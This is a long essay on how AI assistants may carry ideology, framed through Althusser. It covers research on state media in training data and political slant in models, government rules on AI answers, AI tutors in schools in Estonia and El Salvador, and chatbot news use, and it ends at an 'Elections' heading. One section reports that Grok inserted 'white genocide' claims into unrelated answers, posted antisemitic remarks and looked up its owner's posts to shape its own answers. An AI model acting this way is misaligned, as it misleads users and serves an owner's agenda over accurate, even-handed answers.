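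The researchers would need to measure what pupils find obvious as well as their opinions. They could ask an open question, such as who might own a factory, and count how many possibilities each pupil thinks of. They could also ask which of several statements need defending and which "everyone knows". To measure conduct, they could record which courses and jobs pupils choose and, after they leave school, whether they question an unfair instruction at work.

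Althusser's defenders would have to state their predictions before the study began. On his account, pupils with the ordinary assistant should think of fewer alternatives than pupils whose assistant mentions them. The gap should widen each year and last at least two years after the pupils leave school. Future manual workers and future managers should also learn different lessons. If the gap was no wider after four years than after one, or disappeared within months as the social media effect did, the theory would be wrong about assistants.

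Such a study would be expensive and imperfect. Pupils in every group would use other assistants at home, which would shrink the differences between the groups. The developer would replace the model several times in four years, so the researchers would have to keep a record of the assistant's answers. Parents might object to the experiment, although a version that adds viewpoints is easier to defend than one that hides them. Because every pupil would attend school, the study could not show whether schooling itself does what Althusser thought.

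## Who shapes what assistants say

Any slant an assistant brings to a lesson may come from its training text, the company that trained it, a government that regulates the company, or an owner who intervenes personally. The training text is the least direct of these influences, and it can create a slant that nobody intended.

### State media in the training text

In many countries the government controls much of what newspapers and broadcasters publish. This material is plentiful and free to read, so it could easily end up in the training data of American models. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. AI companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers couldn't search it for state media and relied on indirect evidence, mostly from China.

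China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers had 530,694 articles traced to such scripts and 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They counted a match when two documents shared so many five-word sequences that a reader would suspect copying. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. State text is therefore common enough online to matter, but OpenAI or Anthropic might have removed it before training.

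The second study makes that unlikely. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did at least as well on these as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, although the researchers estimated that the state media phrases were harder to predict. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but a model can reproduce a slogan without its other answers changing.

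To find out whether they do change, Waight and colleagues trained a model on more of this text in their third study. They used Llama 2, a small open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. Some copies were trained on scripted articles, some on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics and dates, and some on other Chinese web pages. All then went through the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects, so neither the Chinese language nor the events in the news can account for the whole change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic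 country.

This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers controlled the training text, but its setup is more extreme than ordinary training. Text used late in training tends to have more effect on a model, and the researchers trained these copies on the scripted articles last. A company would mix the same articles into trillions of other words.

The fourth study therefore went back to commercial models and asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, with one answer in each pair translated to hide its original language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese answers weren't just more favourable about everything. In a further test, judged by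 a model, the gap was wider for larger models. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 68.8%.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions people had asked online and got the same result. It also found that when Chinese-language users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of their requests were for text for school essays or work tasks, and only 30% were for information or opinions. Teachers and employers therefore seem to have prompted many of the political conversations in this sample.

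The sixth study addresses a remaining explanation, that people who write in Chinese may be fonder of China with or without a Publicity Department. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so local media supply much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in its own language favoured its government compared with answers in English. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, and it was specific to questions about the country concerned. National pride alone could produce this result only if it were strongest where the press is least free, and a correlation across 37 countries can't exclude that.

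Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, because each has a more innocent explanation. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than anything else does. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in a commercial product is unknown because nobody outside the companies can train the same large model with and without state media.

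The commercial models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, but the researchers reran the cross-national study with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. They have no evidence that any government meant to influence the models. The process resembles Althusser's account of the school, in which no one has to lie. Journalists follow instructions when writing for their own readers, a company gathers whatever text is free, and a user in another country gets an answer that doesn't look like propaganda.

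Institutions other than governments could also have this effect. Waight and colleagues expect it wherever an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases and writes in a language with little other text online. In a smaller test, they found signs of it in public health advice on vaccination. A church with a large website in a language with few speakers could also have this effect.

### Who removes state media, and who doesn't

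Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles from the web text that developers use to train AI models. They separated government-controlled outlets from those, like the BBC, that are publicly funded but editorially independent. Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

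The figure needs some care because state media of both kinds make up only 0.2–0.6% of English pages, and because the researchers applied the 2025 labels, which count Voice of America as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%. The last jump, in 2024, happened mainly because independent broadcasters began blocking the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. Publishers have good reasons to stop AI companies from taking their work without payment, but each one that does so increases the share of the remaining news that comes from governments that give theirs away.

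Small languages are more exposed to state media, which supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. Controlled outlets produce more than half of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. Norwegian Nynorsk has a share similar to Belarusian, 7.7%, but all of it comes from an independent broadcaster.

That last number seems inconsistent with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two probably differ mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who blocked every official address would miss most of the matching text.

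*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian propaganda out of a model it trained for 34 European languages. Tilde first blocked web addresses, using lists that included sites banned by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining text. It then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of all the Russian documents. This probably removed a good deal of propaganda, but the same filter would also remove a Russian dissident's writing against the war. Leaving propaganda out also shapes what a model can produce, and in this case a government regulator helped decide what counted as propaganda.

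Assistants can also draw on state media after training, when they search the web. Li and colleagues had four models answer 720 questions about disputed territories, such as Crimea, with and without articles to consult. Articles from Wikipedia usually made the answers more accurate, by Wikipedia's own standard. Articles from state media made them less accurate in half of the 16 setups and more accurate in two. State media written in English for foreigners made the models' choice of claimant depend most on the language of the question. When the models consulted media from all the rival countries together, their answers were more consistent across languages. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle sources better.

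*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) offers some reassurance. The broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked them, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't contradict Waight and colleagues, because a company can more easily train a model to reject a list of false claims than to correct a generally warm tone towards a government, which contains nothing to fact-check.

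### What developers add

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, put most of the blame on developers. For seven small open models, they compared the base version, which has had only pretraining, with the finished chat version. They gave the models short accounts of conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, to check that any preference was real.

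Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. After post-training, six of the seven had moved in the direction of their maker's country, the Chinese models towards China and the Western ones away from it. These are not the same six, because one Chinese base model behaved oddly and one Chinese chat model moved away from China. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least this lopsided one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the shifts is better evidence, but much of it comes from a single model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base version was neutral, while its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. The other three Chinese models ended up near neutral or slightly against China.

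The title overstates the conflict with Waight and colleagues. Researchers varied the text in the Llama experiment and the post-training in this one, keeping the other constant, and each change made a difference. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a base model may have absorbed a preference that doesn't show up in a forced choice between two letters. Their method is useful to a monitor because anyone can measure what a company added to a model if it releases the versions from before and after post-training.

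*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* compares models from different companies without asking them for their opinions. The researchers simply asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they showed each model its own descriptions and asked how positive they were about the person. Among American models, Google's Gemini was most positive about people associated with equality, minorities and the environment, while xAI's Grok was most positive about people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Baidu's, which serves the home market, was closer to official positions than Alibaba's, which also competes abroad.

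These differences are real enough, but the study didn't establish what caused them. Each model also graded itself, and as Kronlund-Drouault acknowledged, a judge may not detect a bias it shares.

Most claims about the politics of AI rest on a cruder method, the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran it on eight models in 300 variations. Most came out left and libertarian on average. But the results varied considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format, so the result of a single run partly reflects how the test was run. The test also has few questions, and experts choose them. To avoid both problems, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) gives models thousands of real motions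 from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, including every motion from a given period.

Neither method tests what an assistant tells someone who asks for help with a question. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They collected 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and had 7,434 people rate the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. By this standard, the usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's did not, though they leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

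Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average, and people liked these answers only slightly less than answers that simply agreed with them. A company therefore can't easily argue that its customers would reject balanced answers.

Companies have published their own rules and tests. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, requires an objective point of view by default and forbids the assistant from pursuing its own agenda. Anthropic gives Claude pairs of requests from opposite political sides and has a model grade whether both get equally good help. It reports a 94% score for even-handedness (Fortune, 2026). Stray and colleagues object that such company tests are hard to inspect, consider only the American left and right, and leave out human judges. A test in English on American issues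 also does not measure how the same assistant describes China's leaders in Chinese.

### What governments require

China regulates AI answers directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to avoid content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A 2024 technical standard sets out a test for this. Developers must compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. They must also compile at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so one that refused all political questions would fail.

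*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that Chinese models refused more of 145 political questions than foreign models did, and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. Where the model came from mattered more than whether the researchers asked in Chinese or English. Pan and Xu caution that this kind of comparison can't show that regulation is the cause.

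*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined which requests the models refuse. The researchers wrote otherwise identical requests about China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China, which general caution would not explain. The researchers also varied whether a request criticised or supported the government, and whether it expressed an opinion or helped people to organise. Organising affected refusals more than criticism did. The models were reluctant to help with a peaceful rally even when it supported the government.

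Research on Chinese internet censorship had found the same priority, since censors often leave harsh criticism online but remove posts that could bring people onto the streets. In Althusser's terms, this is closer to police work than to ideology. A refusal to draft a leaflet doesn't change what anyone believes about the government, and a monitor who tested only opinions would miss it. The models were also clumsier than human censors. They refused some plain criticism that posed no risk of protest, and the strictest models weren't the hardest to get round.

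These refusals can also cross borders when they're part of the trained model, because they go wherever someone downloads it. Refusals that a developer adds in the online service affect only people who use that service. Liu and colleagues found the difference between China and other places even in models that anyone can download, though their experiments can't fully separate the two cases. A school in Kenya that builds a homework helper on a free Chinese model may therefore import a rule that no Kenyan authority has seen.

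The United States has relied on its purchasing power. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance that December, giving agencies until March 2026 to revise their purchasing procedures. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, evaluations or similar documents, and the order directs agencies not to demand the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The order is milder than the Chinese rules because a company may keep an ideological judgement in its model if it makes that judgement easy for users to see.

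The order formally covers only government purchases. But few companies want to maintain one model for civil servants and another for everybody else, and Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded by adjusting their models using tests of neutrality. It's hard to know how much of this is due to the order, because Meta had already announced in April 2025, three months before it, that it was trying to correct a left-wing lean in its Llama models. Companies may have been responding to the election as much as to the contract terms.

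The order also leaves the government to judge what is neutral. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* argues that no one can define neutrality without taking a political position, so a law that enforces it invites abuse. The researchers would rather governments require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The American order's ban on particular ideas conflicts with this advice, though its disclosure part is compatible with it.

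Latvia's influence on Tilde's model was more modest. The country's regulator had banned some websites for Latvian audiences, and Tilde then used the list when selecting its training data. No AI law was involved. Rules about broadcasting, libel or the monarchy may affect assistants in the same way, which could be one reason Claude declined to write against the king of Thailand.

### When an owner steps in

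On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball or a funny video got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Elon Musk, who owns xAI and grew up in South Africa, had promoted similar claims. The company said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission. It reversed the change and began to publish its system prompts. It didn't name the employee, so the public can't tell whether the employee was carrying out Musk's wishes, guessing at them, or doing neither. The episode shows that one person could alter the answers of a widely used assistant without anyone else's approval.

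Pushing a subject through Grok's system prompt was also a bad way to persuade people. In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction told the assistant to hold the argument until a suitable moment, so many users never saw it. Grok raised its subject without such a moment, and users noticed within hours. An owner who uses the system prompt this way will either reach few users or be noticed. It is easier to slant the answers on subjects that users bring up themselves, as Grok's "Explain this post" button did on abortion.

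Two more cases followed in July 2025. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and blamed a faulty update that made Grok copy the tone of users' posts. The same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for its maker's, and the company added an instruction against this. If that explanation is right, nobody ordered Grok to agree with its owner, which makes this a better illustration of Althusser than the first case, where somebody did give an order.

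Interventions don't all lean the same way. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people after an effort to show more diversity had led to historically absurd images. Waight and colleagues cite this and the Grok episode as examples of control by the developer, which they contrast with the slower influence of training text. Journalists focus mostly on the visible cases, but these are the ones users can catch without help.

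### One ruling ideology or several

Assistants express several competing outlooks on the questions that researchers have tested. Gemini and Grok differ on equality and national sovereignty, and Chinese and American models differ on China. The same American model also answers differently about China depending on the language. Its warmer answers about Xi Jinping in Chinese and Claude's refusals to write against foreign rulers don't fit the idea that an assistant expresses the outlook of the class that owns it.

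Althusser's account works better when applied to one country at a time. It describes how a state reproduces itself among its own people, and in a country with a controlled press, the training text, the language and sometimes the law all push assistants' answers towards the views of those in power. Even a foreign assistant then repeats the same message as local institutions. In the United States, rival owners and a change of president have pulled assistants in different directions, so a common message is much harder to find.

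Rival assistants might still agree about property and work, as Althusser's defenders would expect. Existing research can't settle this, because nearly all of it measures differences. Waight and colleagues compare one language with another. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* subtracts the average of all the groups before it compares regions, which removes whatever the models have in common. The approval test would count a shared ideology as neutral, because if liberals and conservatives both take private ownership for granted, an answer that does the same will please both sides.

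So the evidence suggests there is competition over the issues that parties and governments fight about, but it doesn't settle whether there is agreement on more basic ones. The competition may also make little difference to any one person, because someone who uses only ChatGPT doesn't see Grok's answers, and a pupil uses whichever assistant her school has bought.

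## Schools that adopt AI assistants

Althusser ranked the school first among the ideological state apparatuses because children have to attend, start young, stay for years and take most of what they hear to be neutral. An assistant on a teenager's own phone has at most the last of these advantages, a reputation for neutrality. A ministry of education that adopts an assistant can also require pupils to use it, start them young and keep them using it for years, but national programmes differ a good deal in how many of these they do.

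### What the national programmes give an assistant

In Estonia, adoption by schools adds relatively little to an assistant's influence. OpenAI (2025) agreed to supply secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for educational institutions, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades. The country already had one active ChatGPT account for every four citizens, so many pupils presumably used it before the agreement. The main change under the programme, AI Leap, was that teachers could set work with it. Pupils start at about 16, with at most three years of school left. The agreement gives them access without requiring them to use it, so compulsory schooling extends the assistant's reach only when a teacher makes it part of a lesson.

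El Salvador's plans are closer to what Althusser described. xAI (2025) promised to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. A US$501 million loan from the World Bank (2026) supports digital teaching from grade 2 to grade 11. If Grok covers the same grades, a child could start using it at seven or eight and continue for ten years. Most children would get less, because the average Salvadoran completes only 7.4 years of education, according to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador's Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*.

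In a joint statement with xAI, which appears in Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, the Salvadoran government also presents Grok, the tutor, as a neutral system that puts objectivity and truthfulness first. Seven months earlier, Grok had brought up "white genocide" with baseball fans. The government has also introduced school rules on discipline and courtesy and banned inclusive language, such as gender-neutral word endings, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025). A tutor that follows official policy would presumably observe the ban too, and pupils are more likely to notice a rule posted in the classroom than the absence of certain words from the tutor's answers.

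The figures below for Estonia, Jordan and Kazakhstan come from OpenAI's (2026) progress report on its Education for Countries programme. The Salvadoran figure comes from President Nayib Bukele, quoted in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026).

| Country | Tool | Reported reach | Who runs or pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu | Over 20,000 students, 4,600 teachers | The education ministry, through the AI Leap Foundation |
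| Jordan | Siraj, an education assistant | Over 1 million students, 100,000 teachers | The National Council for Future Technology leads it |
| Kazakhstan | ChatGPT Edu | 84,000 educators trained | Private investors pay |
| Greece | Member of OpenAI's programme | No figure for pupils | Not specified |
| El Salvador | Grok and two other suppliers | Over 1,000 schools | The education ministry, with World Bank support |

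Suppliers and politicians have reasons to choose generous measures of adoption. OpenAI's figure for Jordan counts students who have "engaged" with Siraj, which may include a child who opened it once. For Greece, the company's progress report describes a scheme for start-ups and does not mention classrooms. When OpenAI (2026) launched the programme in January, it said that secondary pupils would usually get access through small pilots, after their teachers had been trained.

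In the first month of Kazakhstan's programme for teachers, 44,000 teachers sent 1.5 million prompts, about 34 each. Pupils may never see the assistant, but a teacher who uses it to plan a lesson on the Russian Revolution passes on its selection of causes as her own. In Slovakia, a team at the education ministry used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers. This could matter more than any pupil's conversation with an assistant, since standards influence how the whole profession works and nobody in the classroom would know AI had helped write them.

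The contract in Kazakhstan is between OpenAI, the financial company Freedom Holding and a regional partner, Bilim Group. It uses no state money, according to *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* (2026). This helps the budget but may make oversight harder, because public spending usually leaves tender documents that outsiders can request.

### What El Salvador's tutors run on

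In August 2026, Elon Musk posted "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele replied that great news would follow within a week (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). The news was that 1,198 pupils in 171 pilot schools had matched the German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science.

Grok can account for little of the result. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the pilot had been running for just over a year and that pupils took the test in June. xAI had announced its partnership only six months before the test. The wider reform began even earlier, with ten schools in 2024, according to *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, 2026).

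Grok is one of three suppliers, along with the education companies Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). An undated job advertisement, Kira's *Implementation Specialist, El Salvador*, describes a planned expansion from 18 schools to 600, so Kira seems to have a large role in the rollout even though Grok gets the publicity. The public accounts don't show which tool ran in which school. Even a full list of suppliers might not show which model pupils were using, because an education company can build its product on another company's model.

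Bukele concedes that the pilot schools weren't a representative sample. The government chose schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. The pilot also trained teachers and brought in new materials, so its results can't isolate the effect of the tutors. About seven pupils per school took the test. In the national PISA tests, the average reading score rose by only two points between 2022 and 2025, to 366, according to *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026).

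The ministry now has a financial reason to get pupils using the technology. The World Bank releases its loan in stages as the country makes progress on learning, stronger institutions and "effective use of technology".

### Who controls the school's version

Several parties can write instructions for ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI trains the model and sets its general rules. Schools can create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions, and OpenAI's agreement with Estonia includes technical help with these. The AI Leap Foundation also adapts the product for Estonian schools. An Estonian history teacher might therefore use an assistant that follows instructions from OpenAI, the foundation and the teacher herself. In Singapore, which joined OpenAI's programme in May 2026, teams from the education ministry and the government's technology agency build some of the tools, which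 gives the state more direct control.

In El Salvador, xAI and the government are developing the system together, but they didn't announce which of them has the final say over the system prompt. They also postponed writing the rules for auditing it. xAI has published Grok's general instructions since the "white genocide" episode, but that doesn't commit it to publishing the instructions for a school version.

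The Salvadoran tutors are supposed to follow the national curriculum. Kira's advertisement mentions local content editors, and its field staff report errors in the lessons to "the editors and authors". People therefore write at least some of the material, and an inspector could read it like a textbook. The tutor's replies to pupils' own questions are harder to inspect because no two conversations are the same.

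A ministry or school can also decide which languages pupils use with the assistant. This matters because the same model may describe a government more favorably in one language than in another.

The available terms include even less about who can read pupils' conversations. Estonia's version has to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but a pupil can't tell from that alone whether her teacher can see what she typed. The University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how more than 20,000 Estonian students learn with AI, which presumably requires some record of use. El Salvador's reform tracks learning in real time. Nobody has to read conversations to track a pupil's scores in fractions, but she can't easily tell whether anything else is tracked. If she suspects that officials can read her questions, she may not ask about the arrests in Bukele's campaign against gangs.

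The system prompt of a national AI tutor deserves particular attention because a ministry that controlled it could change what a million pupils read by the next morning. Unless someone had saved the old version, nobody could later prove what had changed. By contrast, China took six years to introduce its new Politics course province by province, and any parent could read the textbook.

### One history question, two languages and two prompts

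An auditor could start by asking an Estonian school assistant, "What happened in Estonia in the summer of 1940?" In June the Soviet Union issued an ultimatum and sent in troops. In July it held an election with only one list of candidates allowed, and in August it annexed the country. Estonia calls this an occupation, while Russian officials have long said that Estonia joined lawfully. Many pupils in Estonia speak Russian at home, so they could well ask the question in Estonian or Russian.

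The auditor would ask the question in Estonian and in Russian under two system prompts. The first would only make the assistant a tutor for secondary pupils. The second would add a line telling it to give the main facts of a disputed event before explaining how different governments describe it. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor would ask 100 times in each of the four combinations and count how many answers mention the ultimatum, the troops and the single list. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

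| System prompt | Complete answers in Estonian | Complete answers in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor only | 90 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Tutor with the added line | 94 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

With 100 answers in each combination, a gap of 25 between the languages is far too large to be chance, but a gap of 4 could be. These results would show that pupils using the same assistant were getting different accounts of 1940, and that one extra line mostly fixed the problem. They wouldn't show what caused the original gap, which could be Russian state media in the training text, post-training, or the web pages the assistant found that day. They also wouldn't show that anyone intended the gap, or that pupils believed what they read, since Russian-speaking pupils also hear about 1940 from their grandparents.

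The question needs careful wording, because asking in Russian how Estonia "joined" the Soviet Union assumes part of the answer. Scoring involves a choice too, since another historian might also expect an answer to mention the Estonians who supported the new government.

Equal scores in the two languages wouldn't prove that the assistant was neutral. If the added line had told it to follow the national curriculum, the Russian answers would probably have moved closer to the Estonian ones and, in this case, become more accurate. But the same line would work just as well for a ministry with a false curriculum. Consistency between languages shows how firmly someone controls the answers, so the auditor also needs independent historians to judge whether the answers are true.

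### Districts and teachers that refuse

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so it protects the children Althusser thought easiest to influence. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

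The bans are hard to explain with a simple version of Althusser's theory, in which schools pass on whatever suits the owners of large companies. Two public bodies turned down a product that some of the richest companies in the country wanted pupils to use. Althusser could reasonably reply that relative autonomy allows for this, but then the theory can't predict which districts will adopt assistants.

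A school that bans AI assistants also still sets the topics its pupils may ask them about. If a teacher in Los Angeles sets an essay on the New Deal, a pupil can ask ChatGPT about it at home. She will get the consumer version, whose instructions her school didn't write and can't inspect. The ban may still reduce use, particularly among younger children without their own accounts, and it stops the school from lending its authority to the assistant. But a district that wants to know what answers its pupils get from assistants about the New Deal has to test the consumer versions as well. Bans on student use also don't stop teachers from planning lessons with AI, which *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (Gaines, 2026) describes as already common.

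Teachers in a school that adopts an assistant can contradict it in class, have pupils check its answers against a book, or quietly not use it. They are well placed to notice a strange answer, because thirty pupils may bring them versions of it on the same morning. Althusser saw heroism in teachers who resisted the system, but contesting an assistant takes less of it, since a teacher may do so simply because the answer is wrong.

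Teachers find it harder to ignore an AI assistant when the ministry can see who is using it. If a government tracks lessons in real time and receives loan payments partly for using technology, a teacher who doesn't use the tablets will show up in the data. Estonia's programme, which offers access and training, seems to leave teachers more room to ignore the tool. An inspector could test this by asking what happens to a teacher whose class never logs in.

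### What researchers measure

Researchers haven't settled whether students learn more with AI, and Gaines describes the research on how it can help them as extremely limited. The OECD (2026) found in its 2025 international PISA tests that students who didn't use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who did. This doesn't prove that drafting with AI made anyone perform worse, since students who already struggle with writing have more reason to ask for help. Among frequent users, those who used AI to help them learn and had been taught to judge its answers tended to do better than those who hadn't been taught this.

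The studies attached to the national programmes also focus on skills and test results. Estonia's covers learning, thinking and long-term skills, and El Salvador tested reading, mathematics and science. No programme has announced plans to ask pupils what they think about government, property or their country's past. The Chinese textbook study included such questions, so researchers know more about the political effects of one Politics course than about those of AI tutors.

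Test scores also would not show any effect on the jobs pupils go into. In Lima, a programme has brought an AI mathematics tutor and an AI career coach to about 4,500 students in 85 schools, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America’s Schools* (2026). The coach takes over a small part of the sorting that Althusser described. If it suggested engineering to boys and nursing to girls with the same marks, it could affect their lives without changing their political opinions. An auditor could check for this by comparing the coach's suggestions for invented pupils who differ only in sex or neighbourhood.

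Researchers could use Estonia's programme as one way to study whether AI assistants affect pupils' beliefs. It began with the tenth and eleventh grades, so pupils then in the twelfth left school largely without it, and their views could be compared with those of pupils a year younger. But every school started at about the same time, so no region can serve as a control, and the older pupils could already use ChatGPT at home.

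El Salvador's expansion would allow a better test. Bukele plans to reach every public school within 18 months of September 2026, so thousands of schools are still waiting. If the ministry picked the next schools at random, and pupils answered a short anonymous survey before the tutors arrived, researchers could compare schools that already had a tutor with those that didn't. This comparison would be possible only until every school has a tutor.

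## News, elections, public services, workplaces, churches and homes

Outside of schools, the institutions best placed to make people use an AI assistant are employers and public agencies. Researchers know least about what happens in these institutions. They know more about news and elections, where most people can still do without an assistant.

### News and search

Few people depend on a chatbot for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Users tend to follow the news closely already, and people on the far left and far right are more likely than average to use chatbots for news. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access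 news*, reports a higher figure from Ofcom, the British media regulator, perhaps because the Reuters Institute counts only weekly use of standalone chatbots.

Search engines put AI text in front of many more people than chatbots do. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), cites surveys in which about 60% of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results, while roughly 10% get news from chatbots. Google, not the user, decides when a summary appears, and the user can only scroll past it or go to another search engine. The company withholds summaries on some breaking stories and shows original reporting instead, but supplies them for background questions. Althusser would have cared more about the background, because readers learn from it which causes of a war or a strike are worth mentioning.

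In a 2025 test coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, asked four assistants questions about the news and graded more than 3,000 answers. EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Nearly a third had serious problems with sources, such as a missing or wrong attribution, and a fifth had major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for an audience, and the products have changed since the test. The finding about sources still matters, because wrongly attributing a claim to the BBC can lead people to trust it on the BBC's reputation.

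In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so this is roughly four in ten users, although people tend to exaggerate how often they click through.

A third of users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free. Waight and colleagues found that models seem to absorb the slant of a controlled press, so a Turkish reader who doubts her newspaper may be checking it with an assistant whose Turkish training data includes that newspaper. It is not known how often the assistant then agrees with the newspaper.

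Publishers can affect AI assistants' answers by selling their articles or withholding them. OpenAI has signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, News Corp, Axios and others, while the New York Times has been suing it since 2023. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei described the decision in the Columbia Journalism Review as a question of price: "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes."

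Outsiders mostly can't see the licensing terms, so they can't tell whether a licence makes an outlet more prominent. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) gives mixed evidence from a large test in which five models answered an open question about each of 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November midterms. GPT cited the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, which is consistent with the licence having an effect. Grok cited the New York Times most, though Elon Musk often attacks the paper.

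### Elections

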